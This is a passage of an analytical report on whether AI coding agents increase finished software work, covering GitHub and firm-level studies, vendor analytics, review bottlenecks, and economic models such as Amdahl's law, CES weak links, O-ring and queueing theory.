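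The study also does not establish why use stayed flat. The additional apps may be worse, because AI makes it easy to publish software that nobody has properly tested or polished. They may be just as good but compete for the same limited attention, since search results and recommendations have no more space than before. Or they may need more than three months to find users. Of these explanations, only poor quality would mean that the problem lay in producing the software.

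### Software outside the public counts

Most software that companies write for themselves never appears in a public project or an app store. According to GitHub's internal data for November 2025, Demirer and colleagues could use public activity to identify only 24% of the people who used GitHub's asynchronous agent, because the rest used it only in private projects. The people they could identify did 73% of their work with the agent in public projects. The study therefore covers most of what its subjects did with the agent, but provides little information about the larger group who used it only in private projects.

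The counts also miss software that people build for themselves instead of buying. A department that pays for a screen recorder may only need to capture, trim and share clips. Its staff might use an agent to build a tool that does those three things, then cancel the subscription. Public data would show no new release and possibly one fewer sale.

Malo and colleagues describe when it makes sense to build software instead of buying it. The cost of buying includes the subscription, administration, connecting the product to other systems and the expense of being tied to one supplier. The cost of building includes writing and checking the tool, moving data across, hosting, maintenance and the expected cost of failures. Agents clearly reduce the cost of writing. If they reduce the other costs only a little, building will make sense mainly for small, self-contained tools whose users can easily tell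 whether they work.

Survey evidence suggests that some organisations already build software instead of buying it. McKinsey, a consulting firm, gathered 1,719 responses across 97 countries in May and June 2026. Malo and his co-authors report that 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could make its own version with coding agents. Respondents could answer yes even if their organisation had passed up only one minor add-on, and the question did not cover how much money was involved or whether the replacements worked.

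A 2026 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, asked 13,338 people who build software in-house what they make. The most common answer was small scripts (77%), followed by internal tools for their team (63%). Only 19% said they were replacing paid vendors. Much of the unmeasured output is therefore probably small, and some of it may be work nobody would have bothered with before AI, like the elaborate dashboards METR found among its staff's projects. But nobody has counted these tools or measured how much time they save, so their total value could be large even if most are trivial.

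In the US national accounts, software that firms write for themselves fell from 14.0% of private software investment in 2022 to 13.3% in 2025, while packaged software rose from 46.3% to 49.6%. This is evidence against a large move away from buying software, but it is weak evidence about how much firms build, because the accounts value in-house software by what its developers cost. If a team on the same pay makes twenty internal tools a year instead of ten, the accounts record no increase.

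## Do companies finish more work after adopting coding agents?

Companies' task trackers record much work that never reaches a public project or an app store. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used such records to follow work at several hundred companies from written code to finished tasks. They found that coding agents considerably raised the amount of code and the number of pull requests, but the number of finished tasks rose much less, and possibly not at all.

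### How the Harvard study works

The data come from Jellyfish, whose customers connect it to their personnel records, GitHub, Jira, calendars and AI tools (GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code). Chen and Stratton, economists at Harvard, can see when a company started using an AI tool, how much code its engineers wrote before and after, and how many tasks they closed. The economists measure output by resolved Jira issues and by resolved epics, which are groups of issues that make up a project or feature. They treat an issue as resolved once its code is running in production, though each team decides when to close its own issues.

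Chen and Stratton use a staggered difference-in-differences design that compares whole companies instead of teams. They argue that adoption dates depend heavily on how long a company spends on security checks, legal approval and small trials, which should have little to do with how fast its output is growing. That is reasonable unless companies rushed these steps when a big project was coming. If employees privately used agents at companies that had not yet bought them, every estimate would be too small.

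The study uses one adoption date for each company, so its averages include engineers who never use the tool. If half of a company's engineers use agents and write 60% more code, the company's total rises by only 30%. Chen and Stratton say this is probably why the coding gains they found are at the low end of recent research. But including these engineers also lowers the measured gain in finished issues, so the two gains can still be compared.

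### The August and November versions

The paper's 4 August version found no significant rise in finished work after companies adopted agents. Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026) describes a 14 November revision that did find a rise, of borderline significance. *Produktivität mit KI* (Software Architektur im Stream, 2026), a German podcast episode, gives the same numbers of firms and engineers for the revision as Woodruff does. Some of the August review figures below come from *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (Pipeline Mag, 2026), an AI-written article about the paper.

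| | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Engineers | About 700,000 | 720,542 |
| Work events | About 300 million | 445 million |
| Data run from January 2021 to | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | No significant change; more than +12% ruled out | +13.7%, borderline |
| Review time | +49% | +56.1% (from submission to approval) |
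| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |

The new estimate for resolved issues is higher than the 12% that the August version ruled out. One possible reason is that agents became more useful. The revision adds five months in which companies had newer models and more practice with them, and practice seems to matter. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company that aimed to double its merged pull requests. Developers' merges rose by about 12% when they first used AI, but doubled only after roughly nine months of use.

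The sample also changed: the revision has 63 fewer firms but 145 million more work events, an increase of nearly half. The five extra months of data can hardly account for that, because they would have to average 29 million events a month, about six times the earlier average. Chen and Stratton probably also changed which firms or which kinds of event they count, and either change could affect the results.

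Chance could explain the rest of the difference. If "borderline" means that the 95% interval just reaches zero, the interval for resolved issues runs from about zero to 27%. That overlaps with much of the range consistent with the August version's results, so the two versions may be compatible.

The two versions are also compatible on how much of the coding gain carries through to finished work. In the November version, the gain in resolved issues is 38% of the gain in pull requests (13.7 ÷ 35.7). In the August version, the 12% ceiling on the gain in resolved issues is about half of the 23% gain in pull requests, so a share of 38% is possible there too. For the fairly busy GitHub developers in Demirer and colleagues' ninth decile, the gain in releases was also 38% of the gain in pull requests. The exact match is a coincidence, given how uncertain all these figures are. Still, the results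 for both companies and public projects fit better with about two-fifths of the coding gain carrying through than with none or all of it.

Older AI assistants, which suggest code, had much smaller effects. In the August version, they raised lines of code by 12%, commits by 9% and pull requests by 5%, but only the rise in commits was statistically significant. Woodruff reports that in the revision, their effect on resolved issues was essentially zero.

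### Other places the gain could have gone

A count of issues would miss extra output if each issue had become larger. To check this, Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need to resolve each issue, and found that the average predicted time did not change after adoption. Actual time would be an unreliable measure of an issue's size, because AI may shorten it. The result makes it unlikely that managers began writing larger issues. But the prediction relies only on what the tracker records, so it would not change if engineers now wrote more tests or handled more unusual cases under the same description.

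Engineers may open more pull requests for each issue, or use some of the extra ones for improvements that nobody entered in Jira, like the low-value extras METR found among its staff's work. Jellyfish suggests that engineers spend part of the time they save on more testing, more thorough reviews and fixing old problems in the code. This work can be valuable without producing new features, though many teams create issues for such repairs, and the study would count those.

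Companies could also use the gain to finish the same work with fewer people. In the August version, agents had no significant effect on employment. The estimates rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in a company's total staff, as counted on LinkedIn, but only a fall of more than 13.8% in its engineers. The study therefore could not exclude the possibility that a company kept its output constant with 10% fewer engineers, each resolving 11% more issues.

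*Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, a post by Chen and Stratton for Jellyfish, found that engineers did not shift towards more ambitious work, such as planning or collaboration, after adopting AI tools. Chen and Stratton examined the descriptions of about 17 million issues from 500 firms. They had a language model label 1% of the issues by type of work and skills required, then trained a smaller model to label the rest. They counted a task as exposed to AI if it was mainly coding and needed little knowledge of the company, such as tidying up existing code. These tasks made up 54% of an average worker's monthly total before AI, and adoption raised that share by one percentage point. The post covers only Copilot and Cursor as interactive tools, and agents that work alone may have a different effect.

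More recent figures from DX, which sells software for measuring developers' productivity, also show little shift towards new products. According to DX's *AI in engineering Q2 2026 benchmarks research readout* (2026), the largest companies in its data spent about 28 times as much on AI as a year earlier. The "innovation ratio", roughly the share of engineering time spent on new capabilities, rose by about one percentage point.

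### Why review takes longer

Chen and Stratton conclude that code review absorbs much of the gain from agents. Woodruff reports that, in the revision, pull requests waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer and active review took 58.5% longer. Total time to approval rose by slightly less than either part, so the three figures probably don't cover exactly the same pull requests. A longer wait doesn't by itself reduce the number of issues a company finishes in a month, because if every change arrives two days late, the monthly count stays almost the same. The delay reduces output only if reviewers have no spare capacity, so that changes pile up or engineers abandon them.

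Evidence on how people spend their time suggests that capacity was short. Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7%, while labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. Together with the 44% rise in lines of code, this means that each hour of coding produced about 1.9 times as much code as before (1.44 ÷ 0.773). Companies therefore coded much faster and used some of the time they saved to check the results.

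Chen and Stratton argue that agents lower the quality of the drafts, so review time may rise for reasons beyond the larger amount of code to review. In the August version, the share of pull requests in which a reviewer asked for changes rose by 12 percentage points from a starting level of 13%, even though the average size of a pull request did not change significantly. This is consistent with the headline figures, since 30% more lines across 23% more pull requests makes each one only about 6% longer.

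Extra review time can use up the gain from coding agents. Suppose a reviewer needs 30 minutes for a sound pull request and 90 minutes for one that needs changes, including a second look after the fixes. Before agents, engineers submit 100 pull requests a month and reviewers send 13 back, so review takes 63 hours. With agents, engineers submit 123 and reviewers send back a quarter, or about 31, so review takes about 92 hours.

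| | Before agents | More drafts of the same quality | More drafts of lower quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests submitted | 100 | 123 | 123 |
| Share sent back | 13% | 13% | 25% |
| Accepted at the first look | 87 | 107 | 92 |
| Review time | 63 hours | 77 hours | 92 hours |

The number of drafts rises by 23%, but the number that need no changes rises by only about 6%. If reviewers still had 63 hours, they could review about 84 pull requests a month, fewer than before the company bought agents. The review times in this example are invented, but the numbers of pull requests and the shares sent back follow the August estimates.

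The cause matters because it determines the remedy. If the problem is volume, companies can assign more reviewers, as firms did in the August version, where the share of workers who review code rose by 14%. If the problem is quality, Chen and Stratton write that the remedy would require better AI, as Pipeline Mag reports. That seems too strong, because engineers can also check an agent's work before they submit it. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) recommends that teams refuse to review a change until its author has explained its purpose and shown that it runs and passes its tests. This adds work for authors, who now code faster, but saves time for reviewers, who are scarcer.

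Adding reviewers is also hard, because most reviews need someone who knows the code. In the revision, people already familiar with the code carried out 82.8% of reviews. Woodruff says the figure would be 17.2% if companies chose reviewers at random, but that is probably just the share of reviews by people who did not know the code, since the two numbers add up to exactly 100%. A true comparison with random choice would be useful, because 82.8% would be unremarkable in a small team where everyone knows all the code. One junior engineer told Chen and Stratton about a project where only one senior colleague could approve changes, and that colleague looked at the junior's work about once a week.

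### How strong the evidence for worse drafts is

The same engineer's company had begun requiring senior staff to approve all AI-generated code after such code caused outages. Rules like this would increase requests for changes even if the drafts were as good as before. Reviewers may also have become more willing to ask for small improvements, because an agent can make them in minutes. The study's averages can't separate these explanations from a real fall in quality.

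The 35% rise in comments per pull request is even weaker evidence that human reviewers had more to do. AI review tools wrote 23.3% of review comments, according to Pipeline Mag's summary of the August version. If the 35% rise includes those comments, then comments by people rose by only about 4% (1.35 × 0.767 ≈ 1.04), and almost the whole increase could have come from the new tools. Requests for changes and the time spent in review are better evidence.

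If drafts became worse and reviewers missed the faults, users should have reported more bugs. Woodruff says the revision found no significant change in bug reports per developer, with a slightly negative estimate. He takes this as a sign that reviewers are catching the extra faults, and he withdrew his earlier claim that most teams now approve AI-written code without really reading it. But a count of bug reports doesn't distinguish a misplaced button from a failed payment system, and the study has no data on outages. Woodruff adds that companies that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most.

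Review became lighter at the company with the doubling target. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, automated reviews soon covered more changes than human ones, and people increasingly approved code without comment. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* reports that the company did not reverse more changes or fix more of them after merging. The company eventually doubled its merges, so review doesn't have to limit the number of merged pull requests if a company is willing to let people do less of it. But judging success by merged pull requests gives staff a reason to approve quickly, and the doubling doesn't show that they finished twice as much useful work.

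*Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) compared 669 open-source developers, before and after their projects started using agents, with 228 developers in projects without agents. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive in both groups, so agents do not seem to have caused the change. The slower review found at companies like Jellyfish's customers may therefore not occur everywhere people use agents.

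### What other analytics companies measure

The best-known commercial estimate comes from DX, which followed more than 400 organisations for 16 months. Its report *AI productivity gains* found that AI use rose by 65% on average, while pull-request throughput at the median organisation rose by just under 8%. The average throughput gain was 13.1%, according to the slides in LeadDev's *AI in the SDLC* (2026), so some companies gained far more than the typical one. The often-repeated figure of about 10% seems to come from an earlier analysis of 40 companies, which daily.dev summarises. DX's newsletter puts the gain at most organisations at 5–15%, but *The current impact of AI on engineering velocity*, also from DX, puts it at 10–15%.

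DX left out companies that reward engineers for opening more pull requests and those with a recent merger or stock-market listing, which removes some obvious distortions. But it compares companies only with their own past, so its 8% figure is too low if pull requests would otherwise have fallen over those 16 months, perhaps because companies cut staff or took on harder projects. Many of the engineers already used AI when the study began in November 2024, so DX measures the effect of using it more. Chen and Stratton measure what happens when a company first adopts agents, and their revised data run six months longer.

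The two studies show the loss at different points, though people often cite them as evidence of the same bottleneck. Chen and Stratton found a large rise in pull requests but a small one in finished issues, so most of the gain disappears after engineers submit their code. DX found only a small rise in pull requests and did not count finished issues. A delay in review could explain that result if DX counted only merged pull requests, but the result is equally consistent with engineers never having been much faster.

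Faros, another seller of engineering analytics, reports much bigger changes. Osmani summarises its March 2026 data, which cover 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams as they moved from low to high AI use. The median review took 441.5% longer. The average review time and the wait for a first review both roughly doubled, and the average is closer to what Chen and Stratton measured. A median can rise this much when most reviews used to be very quick. If the typical review goes from 10 minutes to 54, while a few still take days, the median rises more than fivefold but the average rises much less.

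Faros also found that pull requests were 51% larger in teams that used AI heavily. Larger pull requests would take longer to review even if the code were no worse, so the Faros figures are weaker evidence for the quality explanation than Chen and Stratton's. Merges without review rose by 31.3%, which Osmani reads as a sign that reviewers could not keep up. But if that is a rise in the number of unreviewed merges, not in their share of all merges, some of it reflects the larger total number of merges. Osmani also doesn't mention a comparison group, so the Faros figures may include changes that would have happened anyway.

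The largest gains appear when people who use AI are compared with people who don't. DX's *AI-assisted engineering Q4 impact report* finds that daily users merge 60% more pull requests than non-users, several times the gain DX measured over time. GitClear, which also sells code analytics, found that daily users produced about four times as much code as non-users but only about 12% more than they had produced a year earlier. Much of the difference between users and non-users must therefore have existed before the users took up AI, and GitClear thinks even part of the 12% arises because stronger developers are more likely to use it. DX's *AI-assisted engineering Q1 impact report* points out that such comparisons are also becoming less informative, because so few non-users are left.

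Commercial interest doesn't explain very well why some reported gains are larger than others. Companies that sell AI tools have a reason to report large gains, but Atlassian's *Reimagining software development around an AI-native SDLC* estimates that the company's own coding agent increased merged pull requests by only 19% across 3,400 repositories. Chen and Stratton's revision reports a 36% increase, although that figure may include pull requests that nobody merged.

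Commercial interest may better explain why the sources agree. Jellyfish, DX and Faros all sell software that helps managers find where work gets stuck, so all three benefit if managers believe that faster coding alone will not deliver results. Chen and Stratton relied on Jellyfish for data, but the company checked their manuscript only for confidential information. Demirer and colleagues reached a similar result using data from Microsoft, which sells AI tools and would have preferred the opposite.

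## Why can one much faster step leave total output almost unchanged?

At companies and among busy open-source developers, roughly two-fifths of the gain in pull requests seems to reach finished work. Several economic models predict a loss like this. Their predictions for what will happen as the tools improve differ because they rest on different assumptions about the steps that AI does not speed up.

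### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that can be divided among them. The same arithmetic applies to any process made of steps. If a step takes a share p of the total time and becomes s times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a feature takes 100 hours from request to release, and coding accounts for 30 of them. If AI makes coding five times faster, those 30 hours become 6 and the total falls to 76, so the whole process is 1.32 times as fast. If coding took no time at all, 70 hours would remain and the process would be 1.43 times as fast. Once coding is down to 6 hours, saving 6 of the other 70 hours would reduce the total as much as eliminating the remaining coding time.

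The law assumes that people can spend the time they save on the next feature. That is reasonable for someone who does every step alone. If one person codes and another reviews, and the reviewer is already busy all day, faster coding lengthens the review queue without producing more features. The law also assumes that each feature needs no more reviewing and testing than before, which is too optimistic if the code gets longer or worse.

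Solving the formula for p gives the coding share implied by the GitHub data. Autocomplete users in Demirer and colleagues' study changed 3.28 times as many lines and published 10% more releases, which fits a coding share of 13%. For synchronous agents, 8.4 times as many lines and 20% more releases fit a share of 19%. If lines overstate how much faster people coded, both shares should be higher. No single share fits both tools, which could mean that agents also speed up other steps, or that different kinds of people adopted the two tools.

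### Weak links

Amdahl's law leaves no room for using more of one input to make up for a shortage of another. In practice there is often some room. A team with plenty of AI-written tests may need less human review, for example. Economists allow for this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

Y = [αX^ρ + (1 − α)H^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here Y is output and α is the weight on code. X might be the amount of code, and H the human work on everything else. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. If code becomes 1% cheaper relative to the other work, a cost-minimising firm will use σ% more code relative to that work.

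When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough code can make up for a lack of reviewers. When it is below 1, they are complements, so extra code adds less and less to output unless human work grows too. As σ approaches zero, the inputs have to be combined in fixed proportions, as each car needs four wheels, and output depends only on the scarcer one. METR valued an engineer's day as the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, which is the case where σ equals 1.

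The next table shows how output changes when code increases and human work stays the same. At the start, 1% more code raises output by 0.5%.

| Elasticity σ | Output with 5 times the code | Output with unlimited code |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.62 times | No limit |
| 1 | 2.24 times | No limit |
| 0.5 | 1.67 times | 2 times |
| 0.25 | 1.26 times | 1.26 times |
| 0 | No change | No change |

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones applies this reasoning to the whole economy and calls the tasks that machines cannot yet do "weak links". According to Demirer and colleagues, Jones shows that fully automating a group of tasks can multiply output by at most 1/(1 − those tasks' share of spending). Jones applies this to software in slides for a 2026 talk at Stanford. Because software makes up 2% of US GDP, even an infinite amount of it would make the country only about 2% richer.

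That bound holds when σ is 0.5. For any σ below 1, the bound is (1 − share)^(σ/(σ − 1)), which is much lower when tasks are stronger complements. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) reports an elasticity of 0.2 in a related model by Jones and Tonetti. At that value, infinite software would add only 0.5% to GDP.

The bound also implies that the largest gains come last. With σ at 0.5, automating tasks that account for half of all spending can multiply output by at most 2, automating 90% by at most 10, and 99% by at most 100. Jones therefore argues that growth will speed up only once the vast majority of weak links have been automated.

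Bayesian Investor objects that Jones assumes a fixed set of tasks. The objection applies to software too, because a team that can produce code quickly can change how it works. It might build three rough versions of a feature and let users choose, which could replace a week of design meetings. A ceiling calculated from the old list of tasks would then be too low.

When σ is 0.5, the CES formula gives the same results as Amdahl's law, with the starting weight of code in place of its share of time. But Amdahl's law assumes that people can move from coding to other steps and that no step can substitute for another, while this version of CES assumes that everyone's effort stays where it was and that code can partly replace it. A researcher therefore can't tell from output figures alone whether code replaced human work or people moved to where they were needed.

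### The layered model

Demirer and colleagues apply the weak-link idea to a single production process with six layers, from lines of code at the bottom to releases at the top. Developers build each layer from the one below, and at every layer after the first, someone has to do additional work, such as deciding which changes belong together or checking that they work.

If the output of one layer is multiplied by A and effort at the next layer stays the same, the next layer's output is multiplied by

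[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ)

The new parameter, θ, is the percentage by which a layer's output initially rises when it receives 1% more from below. The researchers estimated θ and σ from the autocomplete results alone, because autocomplete directly helps only with writing lines. The values that best fit the measured gains at the five higher layers were θ ≈ 0.75 and σ ≈ 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3.

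The calculation starts from the 3.28-fold rise in lines. Raising 3.28 to the power −3 gives 0.028. Multiplying by 0.75 and adding 0.25 gives 0.271, and raising that to the power −1/3 gives 1.54, a predicted 54% increase in files. Putting 1.54 back into the formula gives 30% more commits, and so on up to releases. The table also shows the predictions for agents, using the same two parameters, if they, like autocomplete, helped only with writing lines.

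| Layer | Autocomplete: predicted | Measured | Synchronous agents: predicted | Measured | Asynchronous agents: predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | +54% | +51% | +58% | +187% | +58% | +52% |
| Commits | +30% | +36% | +32% | +109% | +32% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +19% | +11% | +20% | +65% | +20% | +72% |
| Projects | +13% | +14% | +13% | +26% | +13% | +14% |
| Releases | +9% | +10% | +9% | +20% | +9% | No estimate |

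The model's predictions are barely higher for agents than for autocomplete, although agents produced more than twice as much code. Before AI, 1% more lines would have meant 0.75% more files. After the 3.28-fold rise in lines, another 1% adds only 0.08%, because the effort available to turn lines into files is now so scarce relative to the number of lines. Even unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9.5%, compared with the 9% predicted for autocomplete.

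The model predicts only about a third of synchronous agents' gains in files, commits and pull requests. Demirer and colleagues attribute the rest to the help these agents give at later layers, such as editing several files together or summarising changes for a reviewer. The model fits asynchronous agents well except at pull requests, which these agents open themselves.

Improving a later layer increases releases more because the gain has fewer layers left to pass through. In the fitted model, a tool that directly raised the number of pull requests by 20% would increase releases by about 9%, the same gain as from an eightfold rise in lines of code. If this is roughly right, a modest improvement in preparing or checking pull requests could do more for users than another huge increase in the speed of writing code.

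The evidence that agents exceed the model's predictions is much stronger for commits than for releases. Releases rose 20% with agents, about double the model's 9.5% ceiling, but subtracting the increase among Docker adopters as bias brings the rise below that ceiling. The same subtraction still leaves an 86% rise in commits, where the model predicts 32%.

### How much weight the fit can bear

Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised and treat their estimates as suggestive. The model has two adjustable numbers and five results to match, so a reasonably close fit is not very surprising. It fits worst for pull requests, where it predicts a 19% gain, about three standard errors above the measured 11%.

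The data give some information about σ, because σ affects how the gain declines from layer to layer. If σ were 1, each layer would pass on the same fraction of the gain it received, measured in logarithms. The closest fit with σ at 1 gives gains of 69%, 26%, 11%, 5% and 2%, which is too high for files and far too low for projects and releases. A lower σ fits better because it puts most of the loss at the first layer and lets more of the remaining gain reach the last.

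This makes the estimate depend heavily on the drop from lines to files. If some of the extra lines were padding and useful code only doubled, a model with σ equal to 1 and θ equal to 0.62 would give gains of 54%, 31%, 18%, 11% and 7%, about as close to the measurements as the published fit. That model has no ceiling, and tenfold growth in useful code would raise releases by about 23%. Autocomplete users can reject padded suggestions, but they may still accept longer code than they would have typed.

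Where that drop occurs also counts somewhat against the idea that reviewers are the main bottleneck. In the fitted model, the gain falls from 228% for lines to 54% for files, before anyone opens a pull request, and the later losses are much smaller. So the GitHub estimates are good evidence that more lines do not mean proportionally more releases, but they provide little evidence of which human step is responsible.

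Another weakness is that θ and σ are the same at every layer. Saving a few files as a commit takes a developer seconds, while approving a pull request can take a colleague days, so the two probably respond differently to extra work from the layer below. "Projects" is hardly a production step, since the study measures it by how many separate projects a developer worked on that week. The authors interpret the model's final output as the quality of the released software, but they fit it to the number of releases.

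The calculation also holds human effort fixed at every layer, because the model has no simple solution if developers can move their time around. But engineers at Chen and Stratton's companies clearly did move time from coding to review. If autocomplete users also moved time to later steps, that effort produced some of the gains attributed to extra code. The estimate of σ could then be too high or too low, depending on which steps received the time.

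Finally, most of the autocomplete gains used in the fit were smaller than the gains among Docker adopters. If Docker adopters gained because people take up new tools when they are about to be busy, most of the numbers the model matches so well have little to do with AI.

### When quality multiplies

Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model is about quality, whereas the models so far are about quantities. It is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In this model, a product needs many steps, and one bad step can ruin the result. Imas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives the example of a drummer who is only mostly on the beat.

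In the simplest version, you find the chance that the product works by multiplying together the chances that each step goes right. If ten steps each go right 95% of the time, the product works 60% of the time (0.95^10). If one of those steps drops to 80%, the product works only 50% of the time. Making one step perfect raises the chance only from 60% to 63%, because the other nine steps still go right 95% of the time.

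Because the steps' success rates multiply, improving one step also helps more when the others are reliable. Raising one of ten steps from 80% to 95% adds about nine percentage points to the overall success rate if the other nine are at 95%, but only two if they are at 80%. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025) applies the same rule to people by treating a firm's output as the product of its workers' outputs. Under that assumption, a careful reviewer is worth more in a team whose designs and tests are also good.

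Weak links and O-rings, which economists often mention together, limit output in different ways. In a weak-link model, such as a CES model with complements, the hundredth unit of code adds little because there is nobody to use it. In an O-ring model, improving any step's quality by 10% raises output by 10%, and the gains stop only once that step goes right every time.

An O-ring model can also explain why a faster tool might add little output. Suppose the team whose features took 100 hours adopts an AI that makes coding five times faster but lowers the quality of that step from 95% to 80%. The team completes 1.32 times as many features, but the share that work falls to 84% of its earlier level (0.80 ÷ 0.95), so the number of working features rises by 11%. This assumes that the team discards the features that fail. If it repairs them, the lower quality shows up as extra work instead.

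An AI that does a step worse than the person it replaces can still improve the final product if it frees that person to do the other steps better. In the model in *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026), a worker has a fixed amount of time, so automating one task leaves more time for the rest. Suppose AI takes over one of ten steps and succeeds 90% of the time, compared with the worker's 95%. If the other nine steps stay at 95%, the overall success rate falls from 60% to 57%. If the worker uses the freed time to raise those nine steps to 96%, the overall rate rises to 62%.

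The value of automating one task therefore depends on which others are already automated. Gans and Goldfarb find that firms may have to automate several tasks together to profit, even when the technology improves gradually. They also find that workers' income can rise under partial automation, because the tasks still done by hand become more valuable. In software, this might apply to a senior engineer who stops writing routine code and spends the time on design, but it would not apply to one who spends that time reading an agent's mistakes.

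### Fewer checks between steps

People can also save time by checking AI's work less often. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model a process in which AI does several consecutive steps and a person checks only the last result. They call this an AI chain. If the check takes time t and the AI's chances of getting the individual steps right are q1, q2 and so on, the expected human time is

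t / (q1 × q2 × …)

The division accounts for the person having to restart the AI and check its work again whenever an attempt fails. A longer chain fails more often but needs no checks between steps. The paper gives a three-step example in arbitrary units of time.

| Step | Time by hand | Time to check one AI attempt | AI success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
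| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% |

Taken separately, the first two steps are cheaper by hand. The second would cost 11.7 with AI (3.5 ÷ 0.30) but 6 without it. The third is cheaper with AI, at 4.4, so the total is 25 + 6 + 4.4 = 35.4. If the AI does all three in a row, an attempt succeeds only 26% of the time, but each attempt needs only one check, which costs 4, and the expected total is 15.6. The firm should therefore let AI do the second step, even though it usually gets it wrong, because having a person do it would also mean paying for the expensive first step.

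The order of the steps matters for the same reason. In another of the paper's examples, AI does two steps of a process fairly well and two badly. When the two kinds alternate, using AI never lowers the cost, which stays at 28. When the two steps AI does fairly well are adjacent, one check can cover both, and the cost falls to 24.2. Software teams may have a similar problem if an agent can write the code and run the tests but a person has to approve something in between.

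Improvements in AI can also have no effect for a while and then suddenly have a large one. In that example, raising the success rate on the easy steps from 40% to 60% saves nothing, because doing both by hand, at a cost of 16, is still cheaper. Raising it from 60% to 80% makes a chain worthwhile and cuts the cost of the two steps to 9.4. On this account, companies that saw little benefit from early agents could see a large one from a slightly better model.

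The model makes chaining look easier than it is in software. It assumes that the last check catches every failure and takes no longer when the AI has done more steps. According to the paper, chaining would still be worthwhile if each additional step made checking somewhat longer, as long as the extra checking took less time than doing the step separately. More seriously, the model treats each attempt as independent. An agent that has misunderstood what a feature is for will often misunderstand it again, so a success rate of 30% may mean that it always succeeds on three tasks in ten and never on the other seven, where retrying would waste time.

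Some evidence suggests that people already use AI this way. Demirer, Horton and colleagues combined ratings of what AI can do with records of what people use Claude for, and looked at the order of tasks in business processes and occupations. Steps done by AI appeared next to each other far more often than they would by chance. AI was more likely to do a given kind of step when it also did the neighbouring steps. When the steps suited to AI were scattered through a process, AI did fewer of them. A language model generated the order of tasks within occupations, but the same clustering appeared in business processes that practitioners had put in order. These findings don't measure how much time chaining saves.

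### Telling the models apart

All of these models can produce a large rise in code with a small rise in finished work. They differ more clearly in what happens to the time people save and in what a better coding tool alone would do.

| Model | Time saved on coding | Effect of further improvement in coding alone |
|---|---|---|
| Amdahl's law | Goes into completing more features | Gains shrink towards a ceiling |
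| Layered model | Left out of the calculation | Almost no more releases |
| O-ring | Left out of the simplest version | Helps only if the code gets better |
| Gans and Goldfarb | Improves the remaining steps | Depends on how much the extra attention helps |
| Chaining | Lowers the cost of each unit | Small gains, then a jump when a check can go |

Records of how people spend their time are the most useful evidence so far. At the companies Chen and Stratton studied, developers shifted time from coding to review. This is evidence against treating effort as fixed, but it could fit either Amdahl's law or Gans and Goldfarb's model. Data on quality would help to separate those two, because faults per finished feature should fall if the extra attention improves the product. Chen and Stratton found about 14% more resolved issues and no significant change in bug reports per developer, which would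 mean fewer bugs per resolved issue. But both estimates are imprecise, and bug reports may concern code written years earlier.

Researchers could test for a low elasticity by checking whether people who write more code with the same tool also release more. The existing comparison between tools suggests a low one, since Codex users had a larger increase in lines than users of GitHub's own agent but no increase in releases. However, different people chose those tools, so it would be better to follow the same developers as their agents improve, using measures of useful code that padding doesn't inflate.

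Testing the chaining theory requires comparing teams that use the same AI but have different numbers of human checks. The sharp rise in commits among early Claude Code users after Opus 4.5 fits the theory, but a much better AI could cause a jump under any of these theories. GitHub lets projects count an AI's approval towards the number they require, which allows a cleaner test because projects can turn this option on at different times without changing their coding agent. If finished work rises soon after a project drops a human check, and faults do not, the check was holding output back. Projects that trust their automated tests will probably switch first, so they would have to be compared with projects whose tests are equally good.

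## Why does code review slow down, and do AI reviewers help?

Review delays can grow much faster than the number of pull requests. A reviewer who is busy most of the week has little time to catch up when several long reviews arrive together, so each extra pull request lengthens the wait for the others. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a simple formula for this. If pull requests reach one reviewer at random and take varying amounts of time, the average time in review, including the wait, is

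1 / (capacity − arrivals)

Suppose a reviewer can handle 10 pull requests a week. If 7 arrive, the average pull request spends 1/(10 − 7), or a third of a week, in review. If arrivals then rise by 23%, as pull requests did in the August version of Chen and Stratton's study, the reviewer gets 8.6 a week and the average time in review more than doubles.

| Pull requests arriving each week | Share of capacity in use | Average time in review |
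|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 1 working day |
| 7 | 70% | 1.7 working days |
| 8.6 | 86% | 3.6 working days |
| 9.5 | 95% | 10 working days |

When 10 or more pull requests arrive each week, the review queue never reaches a stable length. The blog post *The Final Bottleneck* gives the example of OpenClaw, an open-source project with more than 2,500 open pull requests. After a long enough wait, maintainers can no longer merge many of them because the shared code has changed too much, and the contributors may have lost interest.

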